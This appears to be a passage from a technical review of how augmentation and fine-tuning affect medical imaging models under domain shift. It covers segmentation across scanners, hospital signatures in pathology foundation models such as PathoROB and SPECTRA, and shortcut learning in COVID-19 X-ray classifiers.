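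The references are a more serious problem. Vaish and colleagues took both from earlier publications and describe them as the best models trained on the test datasets. The heart reference comes from the report on the M&Ms challenge. Full and colleagues' winning entry averages 0.884 across the four vendors, so the reference is probably that entry or a similar one. However, 129 of the 200 challenge test patients came from centres that had supplied no labelled training scans. A network trained with labels from every centre might have scored higher, which would make MixUp's share smaller.

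The prostate reference model comes from *Development and clinical utility analysis of a prostate zonal segmentation model* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which trained a network on 223 patients from one hospital in Beijing and used ProstateX only as an external test. The value of 0.826 matches the average of the model's scores for the two prostate zones (0.883 and 0.769) in a random subset of 50 ProstateX patients. For all 141 patients, the average is 0.822. The 26% therefore measures how far MixUp moved one external model towards a better external model, which isn't strictly a share of the OOD gap.

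Annotation shift may also explain part of the difference between those two models. Xu and colleagues drew both the ProstateX outlines that Vaish and colleagues tested against and the outlines used to train the Beijing network, whereas the Prostate158 network learned from another team's outlines. Most of the loss was in the peripheral zone, the outer part of the prostate, where the network with standard augmentation scored 0.558, compared with 0.855 in the inner part. MixUp raised the peripheral score to 0.617 and CutMix to 0.665. Vaish and colleagues attribute the difficulty to anatomical variation between patients, which is also plausible, since the boundary between the zones is sharper in younger men.

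### Randomising contrast

Some methods go further and make the brightness of each tissue unpredictable. Weihsbach, Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *DG-TTA*, tested one called GIN, which passes each training scan through a small network g with random weights and blends the result with the original:

GIN(x) = αg(x) + (1 − α)x

The weights change at every training step, so the same organ appears in a different shade each time. Weihsbach and colleagues trained nnU-Nets on CT and tested them on MRI, a much larger shift than a change of hospital usually causes.

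| Structure | CT training scans | Dice without GIN | Dice with GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs | 20 | 0.320 | 0.763 |
| Abdominal organs | 600 | 0.514 | 0.812 |
| Lumbar spine | 600 | 0.008 | 0.732 |
| Heart | 600 | 0.676 | 0.814 |
| Heart | 12 | 0.158 | 0.368 |

For the abdomen, a network trained on MRI scans from the target dataset scored 0.845, so GIN closed 84% of the gap with only 20 training scans. The 0.845 score is a much sounder reference than those for MixUp, because it comes from the same kind of network and the training data included none of the test scans.

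The last row shows that random contrast can't make up for a very small dataset. Weihsbach and colleagues did better in that experiment by replacing each point's brightness with a description of how similar the patches around it were to one another. Without GIN, this raised the heart score to 0.588 and matched GIN on the abdomen with 20 scans (0.761). Removing absolute brightness from the input can therefore work as well as randomising it.

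The choice of augmentation matters when the modality changes. In *Colormap augmentation*, Heitzer, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained networks to outline the liver on MRI and tested them on three CT datasets. Without augmentation, the Dice scores were 0.562, 0.334 and 0.567. BigAug raised them to between 0.633 and 0.682. Style augmentation, which repaints scans with textures and colours learned from paintings, raised them to between 0.762 and 0.795. The paper's own method, which converts greys into random colour schemes, scored 0.831 on the first dataset. That score is probably optimistic, because the researchers seem to have used the test data to choose the colour scheme for testing. The winning scheme also scored 0.831 in the comparison they used to choose it.

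### Training on synthetic scans

SynthSeg, a network for outlining brain structures, needs no real scans for training. Its training images are made from anatomical maps by giving each structure a random shade of grey. *Robust Segmentation of Brain MRI in the Wild with Hierarchical CNNs* (2022) builds on SynthSeg and also varies the resolution, blurring each image and discarding some of its points to imitate thick or widely spaced slices.

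White matter may be brighter than grey matter in one synthetic image and darker in the next, so the network can't learn to identify tissue by shade and has to use shape and position instead. Because the label map matches the synthetic image exactly, errors in the original labelling can't make the training labels wrong, as Hoffmann points out.

*SynthSeg* (2021) tested its network on 5,000 scans from eight datasets, with six modalities and ten resolutions. Without retraining, the network was almost as accurate as supervised networks tested on the type of scan they had trained on. It did slightly better than leading domain-adaptation methods when the shift was small and considerably better when it was large, although those methods usually need images from the new setting.

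Hoffmann's review compares several synthetic-training methods with the best alternative on each test dataset. The synthetic method for outlining structures in adult brains averaged 0.3 Dice points (out of 100) behind the best alternative across four MRI contrasts and CT, and that alternative was often a different method for each dataset. The average difference was zero for separating the brain from the rest of the head, across nine types of image that included CT and PET. Results were weaker for aligning scans of the same patient from different dates, with a difference of 2.3 points in one analysis. Hoffmann concludes that synthetic training doesn't always give the highest accuracy but avoids the gross errors that simpler methods can make on unusual scans.

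These comparisons are between complete methods, so they don't show how much each random step contributes. Synthetic training also removes absolute brightness as a sign of disease, because the shades are random, and tests on healthy anatomy would not reveal this loss. Hoffmann considers the approach compatible with self-supervised learning, even though it needs anatomical maps.

### Noise and chest X-rays

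There is less evidence on diagnosis, and it is harder to interpret. In *Noise Injection*, Mai and Hall (2025) trained a classifier to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia on chest X-rays. They froze the encoder of a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights and trained only the final classifier on about 500 images. During training they randomly added four kinds of noise, including Gaussian noise and scattered black and white pixels. They repeated the experiment with four pairs of training sources and ran each version 31 times. The table gives average AUROCs without and with noise.

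| COVID-19 source | Pneumonia source | Familiar, without | Familiar, with | External, without | External, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain (BIMCV) | Spain (PadChest) | 0.886 | 0.858 | 0.827 | 0.879 |
| Germany | US (NIH) | 0.925 | 0.905 | 0.747 | 0.774 |
| Germany | Spain (PadChest) | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.721 | 0.768 |
| Spain (BIMCV) | US (NIH) | 0.895 | 0.790 | 0.661 | 0.713 |

Noise improved the external score in every case, by 0.027 to 0.052. Mai and Hall emphasise the narrower gap between familiar and external scores, but this is less informative because the gap also narrows when the model gets worse on familiar images. That decline accounts for about two-thirds of the 0.156 reduction in the last row.

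In every training set, all the COVID-19 images came from one dataset and all the images of other pneumonia came from another. A model could therefore get the right answer by recognising the dataset, and the nearly perfect score of 0.999 on familiar data suggests that it did. Mai and Hall had cropped the images to the lungs to limit cues to their source. In the external tests, each dataset also supplied only one of the two classes, so it is unclear whether the gain came from better recognition of disease or from different accidental cues.

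Because the encoder was frozen, adding noise could only lead the classifier to rely on features that survived the noise, not change which features the encoder computed. Adding noise during self-supervised pretraining is quite different, and it had mixed results on brain scans in Fedorov and colleagues' experiment.

### Lymph nodes on ultrasound

Han, Qu and colleagues also tested augmentation at a second hospital in a larger clinical study, *ViT-radiomics fusion for lymph node classification in ultrasound images* (September 2026). Their model classifies lymph nodes as benign or malignant by combining a frozen vision transformer, which has small trainable adapters, with 477 measurements of each node's brightness, shape and texture. They developed it on 1,273 images from one centre. The second centre provided 374 images, some from a manufacturer absent from the training set.

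| Augmentation | AUROC, first centre | AUROC, second centre (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 (0.74–0.85) |
| Weak: crops and flips | 0.95 | 0.83 (0.79–0.88) |
| Weak and strong: also blur, sharpness, brightness and contrast | 0.95 | 0.85 (0.80–0.89) |

The scores at the second centre rise in the expected order, but the intervals overlap considerably, and Han and colleagues don't report a statistical test comparing these versions directly. Augmentation raised the score by 0.10 at the first centre and by 0.05 at the second. But the first centre's scores may be inflated, because Han and colleagues split its data by image, so pictures of the same patient could be in both the training and the test set.

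More importantly, all three versions had already trained on 32 benign and 32 malignant labelled images from the second centre, so it was no longer unseen. Training on these images raised the fully augmented model's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.85 and the share of malignant images it detected from 31% to 70%. Han and colleagues did not test the other two versions without these images, so the study cannot show what augmentation would do at a hospital that supplied no labels.

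### Outlining compared with diagnosis

The table compares the gains on data from new sources. Dice and AUROC use different scales, so the gains are comparable only within each task.

| Family | Outlining structures (Dice) | Diagnosis (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked intensity and spatial alterations | +0.30 with 8–26 training scans; +0.02 with 465; +0.01 across six prostate sites | +0.05 on ultrasound, after adaptation |
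| Noise alone | +0.09 with BigAug's small datasets | +0.03 to +0.05 on chest X-rays |
| MixUp | −0.01 to +0.03 | Not tested on scans |
| CutMix | +0.01 to +0.07 | Not tested on scans |
| AFA | Up to +0.01 | Not tested on scans |
| Random contrast (GIN) | +0.14 to +0.72 from CT to MRI | Not tested on scans |

Segmentation should gain more. The edge of an organ stays in the same place when the organ's brightness changes, so even extreme intensity alterations leave the label correct, whereas a diagnosis may depend on the shade or texture that the alteration disturbs. Segmentation also has a label for every pixel, which gives the network much more information per scan.

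Classification and segmentation networks can also learn different shortcuts. If one hospital treats sicker patients, recognising that hospital helps a classifier guess the diagnosis. It helps a segmentation network much less in finding the edge of a prostate, although the hospital's typical positioning or outlining style could still mislead the network.

The evidence for a general difference between classification and segmentation is nevertheless weak. No study here tested the same augmentations on both tasks with the same scans, and the largest segmentation gains come from tiny training sets or from a change between CT and MRI. Results elsewhere also contradict the pattern, as stain jitter greatly improved a tumour classifier, while augmentation barely improved the outlines of the optic disc and cup on unseen retinal photographs. The task seems to matter no more than how closely an augmentation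 matches the actual shift and how much variety the training data already contain.

None of these studies tested augmentation prospectively, on patients who arrived after the model was finished. Han and colleagues' study was retrospective, and they call for prospective validation. SynthSeg is used in practice through FreeSurfer, a software package for analysing brain scans, but this use doesn't isolate the effect of its randomised training images. A hospital could isolate such an effect by running two models that differ only in their training augmentations on the same incoming scans, and withholding the results from clinicians until the comparison was complete.

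## Hospital signatures inside self-supervised pathology models

Testing a model at a new hospital measures its performance there, but not whether its encoder's output still contains information about where each slide was made. Researchers have looked for these hospital signatures directly in the output and found strong ones in nearly every pathology foundation model they have examined, even though many recent models use DINOv2, whose standard recipe includes colour augmentation. Several groups have since tried to weaken the signatures after pretraining, using either synthetic augmentation or real images of the same tissue taken with different stains and scanners.

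### Predicting the hospital from the encoding

The most direct check for hospital signatures is to freeze the encoder and train a simple probe to predict the hospital instead of the disease. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten foundation models this way in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, using 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) that covered five cancers and five medical centres. Their probes identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%.

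They also tested a small encoder designed to be more robust. The probe's accuracy was only 69% for the centre, but it was also low for the cancer, at 49%. A weak hospital signature can therefore mean that an encoder captures little information overall.

Each slide supplied ten patches, and the paper does not describe keeping them together when splitting the data, so some of the probes' accuracy may come from recognising individual slides. De Jong and colleagues also examined the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a patch the most common label among the patches most similar to it. They identified the neighbours responsible for each error in breast and colon cancer, which both had slides from all five centres. These neighbours showed a different cancer from the misclassified patch, so they could not have come from the same slide. If the encoder ignored the centre, about a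 fifth of them would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones came from the same centre.

Logistic regression was also more likely to misclassify the patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong because of the hospital they came from, although a linear probe of this kind might in principle learn to ignore the hospital.

### The robustness index

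The main benchmark for this problem is PathoROB, which Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* and published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. Its robustness index (RI) measures whether patches lie close together because they show the same biology or because they come from the same hospital. For each patch, the benchmark finds the k most similar patches and counts two kinds of neighbour:

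- **SO:** same class (such as tumour), other hospital
- **OS:** other class, same hospital

It adds up each count over all patches and calculates

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

Suppose k is 10 and the dataset has only three patches to score.

| Patch | Same class, same hospital | SO | OS | Other class, other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

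SO totals 6 and OS totals 2, so the index is 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75. The third patch doesn't affect the index, because when neighbours match on both properties, we can't tell which one made them close.

An index of 1 means that no neighbour shares only the hospital. The value expected by chance depends on the dataset. With two classes of equal size, random neighbours would give 0.5 for two equally sized hospitals and 0.8 for five, because with five there are four other hospitals but only one other class.

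The earlier index from de Jong and colleagues has the same name as PathoROB's but a different formula, so their scores are not comparable. The earlier index divides the number of neighbours of the same class by the number from the same hospital, which in the example is 27/23, or 1.17. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out that many real patches resemble the third one in the example. On the Camelyon slides, with k set to 11, only 10% to 46% of patches contributed to the index, depending on the encoder, so the index scored different encoders on different patches. Their alternative, CRoMa, searches as far as needed to find SO and OS neighbours for every patch, then compares the average distances to the nearest few of each kind. The two measures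 ranked 20 encoders almost identically (rank correlation 0.95), so the index seems adequate for broad comparisons but less reliable for small differences.

### What PathoROB found

PathoROB covers 20 foundation models, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that helped develop it, probes identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that PathoROB's robustness index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and that robustness correlated with the amount of training data (0.692). Models that also learned from text reports were among the most robust.

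Grisi and colleagues' results on Camelyon illustrate that ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of the hospital signature. The first two columns of numbers are the balanced accuracies of nearest-neighbour probes.

| Encoder | Tumour or normal | Hospital | RI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.806 |
| UNI2-h | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.515 |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.108 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.954 | 0.999 | 0.019 |
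| DINOv2-B (everyday images) | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.561 |

UNI and Virchow2 recognised tumours about equally well, but their indices were 0.108 and 0.806. DINOv2-B, which had no pathology pretraining, had a higher index than 12 of the 20 pathology encoders. Pretraining on slides may strengthen the hospital signature because it rewards the shared-stain shortcut. But DINOv2-B also recognised tumours less accurately, so part of its advantage may come from capturing less detail of every kind.

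The hospital signature can cause serious errors if hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. In one PathoROB experiment, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

Kömen and colleagues tried to correct such errors without retraining the encoder. They combined stain normalisation with batch correction, which adjusts the encodings to reduce systematic differences between hospitals. This reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. De Jong and colleagues had predicted this difficulty. They argue that the directions encoding the hospital probably overlap with those encoding biology, partly because hospitals treat different patients, so removing the hospital information would also disturb the biological information.

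PathoROB compares already trained models that differ in size, data, objective and augmentation, so it doesn't show how much the augmentations used in pretraining strengthened or weakened their hospital signatures.

### One slide on several scanners

Scanning the same slide on several devices isolates the effect of the scanner, as Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues did in *Scanner-induced domain shifts undermine the robustness of pathology foundation models* (2026). *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that they found AUROC largely stable across scanners while calibration shifted, so the same predicted probability could correspond to different observed frequencies on different scanners. Neither model size nor pretraining scale reliably predicted robustness. This contrasts with the correlation in PathoROB, but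 the two studies measured different things, and PathoROB's hospitals differ in more than their scanners.

Repeated scans can also serve as training data. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, collected slides from 323 lung cancers, each scanned on six scanners. Their method, ScanGen, leaves the foundation model frozen and trains a small network on its output. One part of the loss pulls together encodings of the same specimen from different scanners, and another pushes apart encodings of different specimens from the same scanner. At the same time, the network learns from labelled slides to predict mutations in the gene EGFR, which help doctors choose a treatment.

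The table gives results for 224 specimens that ScanGen had not trained on. Scanner variation is the spread of a specimen's six outputs divided by their average size, so lower is better.

| Encoder | AUROC without ScanGen | AUROC with ScanGen | Variation without | Variation with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.768 | 0.389 | 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.744 | 0.401 | 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.443 | 0.206 |
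| Prov-GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.324 | 0.215 |

ScanGen reduced variation across scanners by 8% to 69%. The AUROC gains of 0.011 to 0.034 are less certain because the test set is small and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. The test specimens were new, but the scanners were the same six used in training. In a separate experiment, training on only three kinds of scanner still reduced variation across all six by 27%. A varied selection of scanners worked best, and two similar Leica scanners added little.

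ScanGen produces a network for one task, so a team would have to repeat the training for each new task. Changing the encoder could help with many tasks at once.

### Adapting the encoder with synthetic augmentation

In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) continued the self-supervised training of two existing encoders, Phikon and Virchow2, with much stronger augmentation. They used DINO with the full range of hues, large changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, and strong blur. They avoided solarisation, which produces colours that no laboratory would, and strong stretching, which distorts cells.

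Retraining such large networks in full is expensive, so Bøe and colleagues trained adapters. In the basic version, called LoRA, the original weight matrix W stays frozen and training adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + AB

Their version, DoRA, also learns the size of the weights separately from their direction.

The data came from three collections of patients with one type of lung cancer: TCGA, a hospital in northern Norway and a hospital in Mainz, Germany. Models that predicted survival using the original encoders generally did worse on collections they had not trained on. Bøe and colleagues then trained a separate adapter on each collection and tested whether the encodings still grouped by source. They took 100 patches from each slide, sorted all the patches into 200 clusters and calculated each cluster's purity, which is the share of its patches from the most common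 collection.

| Encoder | Original purity | Purity after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.986 | 0.567–0.596 |
| Virchow2 | 0.632 | 0.501–0.573 |

Before adaptation, nearly every Phikon cluster came from a single collection. The adapted encoders may have mixed the collections even more thoroughly than their purity scores suggest. Bøe and colleagues give one third as the ideal purity, but TCGA supplied 498 of the 1,020 slides, so clusters that mixed all the patches at random would have a purity of about 0.49.

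An encoder that had discarded the biology would also produce random mixing. When Bøe and colleagues inspected the clusters, they saw patches with similar tissue but different colours, which suggests that the adapted encoders still captured biology. But they did not repeat the survival test with the adapted encoders, so it is unknown whether predictions at the other hospitals improved.

The evidence that strong augmentation caused the change is also limited. In a brief trial with weaker augmentation, the collections mixed less in plots of Phikon's encodings. The paper gives no purity scores for that trial. Those scores would have helped separate the effect of augmentation from that of further training on lung cancer slides.

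### Adapting the encoder with matched real images

SPECTRA, the method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, learns from real differences in appearance instead of simulated ones. It trains on PLISM, a public dataset of 46 tissue types cut into consecutive thin sections, which were stained in 13 ways and each scanned on seven devices. This gives 91 versions of the same tissue, and SPECTRA uses 16,278 aligned patches from each.

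Each training step uses 900 locations, each imaged under two combinations of stain and scanner. For each patch from one combination, the encoder has to find the patch of the same location among all 900 from the other. The loss is nearly the same as SimCLR's, apart from extra weights for similar tissue, which hardly affected the index in most tests. The negatives are chosen differently, with all 900 candidates sharing one stain and scanner, so recognising either doesn't help find the match and the encoder has to use the tissue. As in Bøe and colleagues' experiments, only small adapters are trained, with at most 4.4% as many weights as the encoder.

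The table shows the average RI on three PathoROB datasets and the average AUROC on 38 slide-level tasks, such as predicting gene mutations. The figures after SPECTRA are averages over three training runs.

| Encoder | RI before | RI after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 0.649 | 0.687 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 0.888 | 0.660 | 0.678 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 0.675 | 0.698 |
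| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.664 | 0.690 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 0.673 | 0.690 |
| Virchow | 0.815 | 0.890 | 0.661 | 0.684 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.679 | 0.688 |

Every encoder improved on both measures, and the weakest ones gained most on the RI. The RI gains are somewhat inflated because the developers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. The AUROC gains don't have this problem, but they are smaller, from 0.009 to 0.038, and the tasks did not specifically test transfer to an unseen hospital.

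SPECTRA also helped with stains and scanners outside its training set. The developers held out two scanners and three stains, then tested how often each encoder found the matching patch among 256 candidates. Accuracy rose from 75–98% to at least 99% across scanners, and from 56–83% to 88–93% across stains. However, the tissue locations had appeared in training under other conditions, so the test covered only new appearances of familiar tissue.

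### A similar gain from an undisclosed method

In July 2026, four months before SPECTRA, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues reported similar improvements in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned ten encoders without labels and raised the mean RI from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.81 and UNI2-h from 0.76 to 0.91, close to SPECTRA's results. The original Phikon improved less, from 0.48 to 0.63.

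Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's encodings of the Camelyon slides clustered by hospital rather than by diagnosis. After fine-tuning, they clustered by diagnosis, although none of the five hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning. The reported 43% gain in performance on other tasks is based on the encoders' ranks, which makes the improvement sound larger than it was. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6.

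The paper's main weakness is that it does not explain how the fine-tuning works. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* notes that, as of September 2026, Filiot and colleagues had not specified the training objective, the data or how they formed training pairs, and had not released the training code. They had released two of the ten adapted encoders, which other researchers can test, but the method cannot be reproduced. It is also unclear whether the gains came from synthetic augmentation, matched images or something else.

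When H-Optimus-0 encoded the same tissue from different scanners, each scanner seemed to shift the encodings by a constant amount, a pattern that a correction to the final output might remove. Filiot and colleagues conclude that correcting only the output cannot remove the whole effect, because fine-tuning improved the matching of patches across scanners throughout the network, with comparable results about eight layers earlier. This is consistent with PathoROB's batch-correction results, but the experiment did not test such a correction directly. Because details of the training data are missing, it is also hard to judge how new the test scanners were to the fine-tuned encoder.

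### What SPECTRA made worse

SPECTRA worsened calibration on average for four of the seven encoders. For Midnight-12k, Virchow2 and UNI2-h, the change was larger than the variation between training runs. Much of the worsening occurred on two small breast datasets. On one of them, which had only 132 test images, UNI2-h's average calibration error rose from 8.4 to 23.4 percentage points, even though its classification score improved. Estimates from so few images are unstable, but a hospital that relies on predicted probabilities would need to recheck them after adapting an encoder.

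The clearest loss was on TCGA-uniform, which tests recognition of 32 cancer types. The developers tested all seven encoders with three kinds of simple classifier, and scores fell in 20 of the 21 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 points. They say the original encoders may have scored well partly by recognising which hospital an image came from, or SPECTRA may have removed useful biological information.

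The first explanation is plausible because each site code in TCGA corresponds to one hospital and one cancer type, so recognising the site reveals the cancer. But the share of neighbours with the correct cancer also fell in PathoROB's TCGA data, which pairs the same two cancers with the same two hospitals. The decline was smaller, at 0.010 to 0.030 for every encoder. Recognising the hospital would not have helped there, so some biological information may have been lost. Alternatively, the original encoders may have grouped patches by slide or patient, which would also bring patches of the same cancer together.

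SPECTRA's training pairs may teach its encoder to ignore small but real biological differences. Two scans of one section show exactly the same cells, but two stains require neighbouring sections, which contain slightly different cells. The encoder is trained to treat these neighbouring sections as identical.

### Synthetic or real variation

None of these studies directly compares synthetic augmentation with matched real images. Virchow2 is the only encoder that both Bøe and colleagues and the SPECTRA team adapted, but one group measured cluster purity on lung cancer and the other measured RI on other datasets.

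Matched images include the scanner differences that recolouring leaves out, but they cover only the stains and scanners in the collection, and PLISM comes from a single institution. All its sections come from the same prepared tissue, so SPECTRA has no examples of how hospitals differ in preserving tissue before they cut it. Synthetic colour changes can produce variation beyond any existing collection and need no special slides, but some of that variation may be unrealistic.

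A fair comparison would start from one encoder and train the same adapters on PLISM in three ways: with synthetic changes to a single version of each patch, with matched real versions of each patch, and with both. It would then test each adapted encoder on a diagnostic task at hospitals absent from all the training data.

### From a better index to a better diagnosis

A large change in RI can accompany a small change in accuracy. On Camelyon, SPECTRA raised Phikon-v2's RI from 0.023 to 0.775, but the balanced accuracy of a nearest-neighbour tumour classifier rose only from 95.5% to 96.5%. The original encoder already placed most patches near others with the same diagnosis from the same hospital. RI excludes those neighbours, but the classifier can use them to predict correctly when the training data includes that hospital.

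Robustness matters more when images come from a new hospital or when the training data link hospital to diagnosis. Grisi and colleagues found that encoders with a higher median CRoMa lost less accuracy in linear probes when the training data contained such a link. This supports using these measures to identify encoders at risk, but a correlation across different encoders doesn't prove that raising one encoder's score will prevent errors. Filiot and colleagues also caution that RI does not directly measure robustness on particular tasks, and SPECTRA's developers acknowledge that they did not measure diagnostic accuracy.

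An encoder can rank patients correctly at a new hospital and still produce wrong decisions there. Most diagnostic tools classify a result as positive when its score is above a fixed threshold, and a new scanner can shift every score without changing their order. Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) measured this effect in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*. They trained small networks to imitate foundation models that recognise dividing cells, using stain colour jitter on some of the training images. On unseen scanners, these ResNet-18 networks had a higher AUROC than the same network trained without a foundation model (0.879 to 0.894, against 0.872), but their F1 score, which depends on the threshold, showed no clear improvement. For the network that imitated H-Optimus-0, adjusting the threshold with unlabelled images from the new scanner raised F1 from 0.725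 to 0.762 without changing the encoder.

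## Tests for shortcut learning: whether augmentation removes a false cue or hides it

A model trained with augmentation can become insensitive to one cue that identifies the hospital, such as stain colour, and still base its diagnoses on another. Its scores on recoloured images would improve even though it still relied on a shortcut. To tell whether augmentation removed the shortcut or hid it, researchers need tests in which the hospital does not predict the disease.

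### A model that only recognises the hospital

Suppose half the images in a training set come from hospital A and half from hospital B, and disease is present in 80% of A's images and 20% of B's. A model can label every image from A diseased and every image from B healthy without learning anything about the disease. The table gives this model's accuracy on three test sets of 1,000 images.

| Link between hospital and disease | Diseased, A | Healthy, A | Diseased, B | Healthy, B | Accuracy |
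|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 80% |
| Absent | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Reversed | 100 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 20% |

Now suppose the two hospitals differ in both colour and sharpness, and the model tells them apart by colour. Its developers add strong colour jitter and retrain it. Colour no longer identifies the hospital, but sharpness still does, so the new model uses sharpness. Recolouring the test images doesn't change its predictions, but its accuracy on the three test sets is still 80%, 50% and 20%, because it relies on the hospital as much as before.

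Real models usually use both a shortcut and genuine signs of disease, which makes the shortcut harder to notice. If a model is right on 90% of the images where the hospital points to the correct diagnosis and on 60% of the others, its three scores are 84%, 75% and 66%, and the first looks respectable on its own.

### COVID-19 X-rays: markers and shoulders

Early COVID-19 detectors had an even stronger link to exploit, because their positive and negative X-rays came from different collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this with two datasets. The first took its positive images from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from publications and websites, and its negative ones from a US hospital's collection of 112,120. The second took its positive and negative images from two separate collections in the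 Valencia region of Spain. They fine-tuned a supervised DenseNet-121, starting from ImageNet weights, on one dataset and tested it on the other.

Models trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance on the second, Spanish dataset, and models trained on the Spanish data also did badly on the first. Simpler networks did no better. To check whether the Spanish positives were just milder cases, the team counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the loss persisted.

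They then edited individual images. X-rays carry small markers that show the left or right side of the body, and their style differed between collections. When they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. In each test, at least 996 of 1,000 similar edits to random patches had a smaller effect. These figures come from individual images, so they show how strongly the model could respond to a cue but not how often the cue determined the prediction.

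A test at another hospital can miss such a shortcut. The difference in shoulder position was similar in both datasets, so a model that relied on it would keep some of its accuracy on the external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. The direction of that conclusion is convincing, but they did not measure the share.

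They mention no augmentation in their description of the training procedure, so they identified the shortcuts without testing this remedy. Random crops would often cut off a corner marker, and random shifts would vary the position of the shoulders. Neither would do much to reduce a difference in contrast between the collections. Mai and Hall's noise experiments on similar COVID-19 data don't settle whether augmentation removes a false cue or hides it, because the sources of those images were also tied to the diagnoses.

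A later paper, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, describes a way to test the datasets themselves using "shortcut detectives", classifiers that each respond to one image property. If a sharpness detective can separate the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the others, sharpness is a possible shortcut there. Tests with these detectives revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three was BIMCV, which also supplied the Spanish positives for DeGrave and colleagues. The two sets of results are compatible, because DeGrave and colleagues took their negative images from another collection, and a sharpness or contrast detective isn't designed to find markers or shoulder positions. Such tests could help developers choose a targeted augmentation,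 but only for properties they thought to test.

### Information that survives noise and blur

Some information is spread so widely through an image that no single alteration removes it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained supervised networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally can't see in a scan. Across three collections of chest X-rays, the AUROC for identifying Black patients was 0.94 to 0.99 on images from the same collection as the training data and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from a different collection.

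They then degraded the images from one collection, MIMIC-CXR:

- **Lower resolution:** AUROC stayed above 0.95 down to 160 × 160 pixels and was still better than chance at 4 × 4.
- **Noise:** 0.74 to 0.80.
- **Blur:** 0.64 to 0.72.
- **Coarse patterns filtered out:** performance stayed high even when radiologists could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray.
- **One-ninth of the image:** in most cases, almost as good as the whole.

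Gichoya and colleagues' results support the reading that noise and blur removed much, but not all, of the information about race. This is more moderate than their conclusion that no reasonable amount of noise or loss of resolution prevented the networks from recognising race. They did not report how well a network could diagnose disease from the same degraded images, so it is unclear whether any level of noise would hide race without impairing diagnosis. They also couldn't identify the features that the networks used to recognise race, so an augmentation can't be designed to target them.

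These results show that information about race is available to a model that benefits from it, but they do not show that diagnostic models use it. The researchers trained the networks to predict race, and the study did not measure new disparities in diagnosis.

The source of the information is also uncertain. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65, so these factors don't seem to explain the result. But the AUROC was only 0.75 after training on data with an equal distribution of diseases, so disease may have mattered more than those scores suggest. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reached a different result with heart ultrasound. Its models predicted age and sex well across institutions, but they predicted race less accurately and transferred poorly. They seemed to infer race from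 known confounders, which are patient characteristics that differed between the racial groups in the data. The information a network can extract from an image may therefore depend on the type of scan.

### How contrastive pretraining can favour an easy cue

The cue helped these supervised networks predict their labels. In contrastive pretraining, a cue can be useful without labels because it helps the encoder find the matching view. Suppose a SimCLR batch has 1,024 images, drawn equally from four hospitals. If both crops of an image show the hospital's stain, recognising the stain narrows the search to about 256 images, though the encoder still has to distinguish images from the same hospital. A small marker in one corner helps less, because many crops leave it out.

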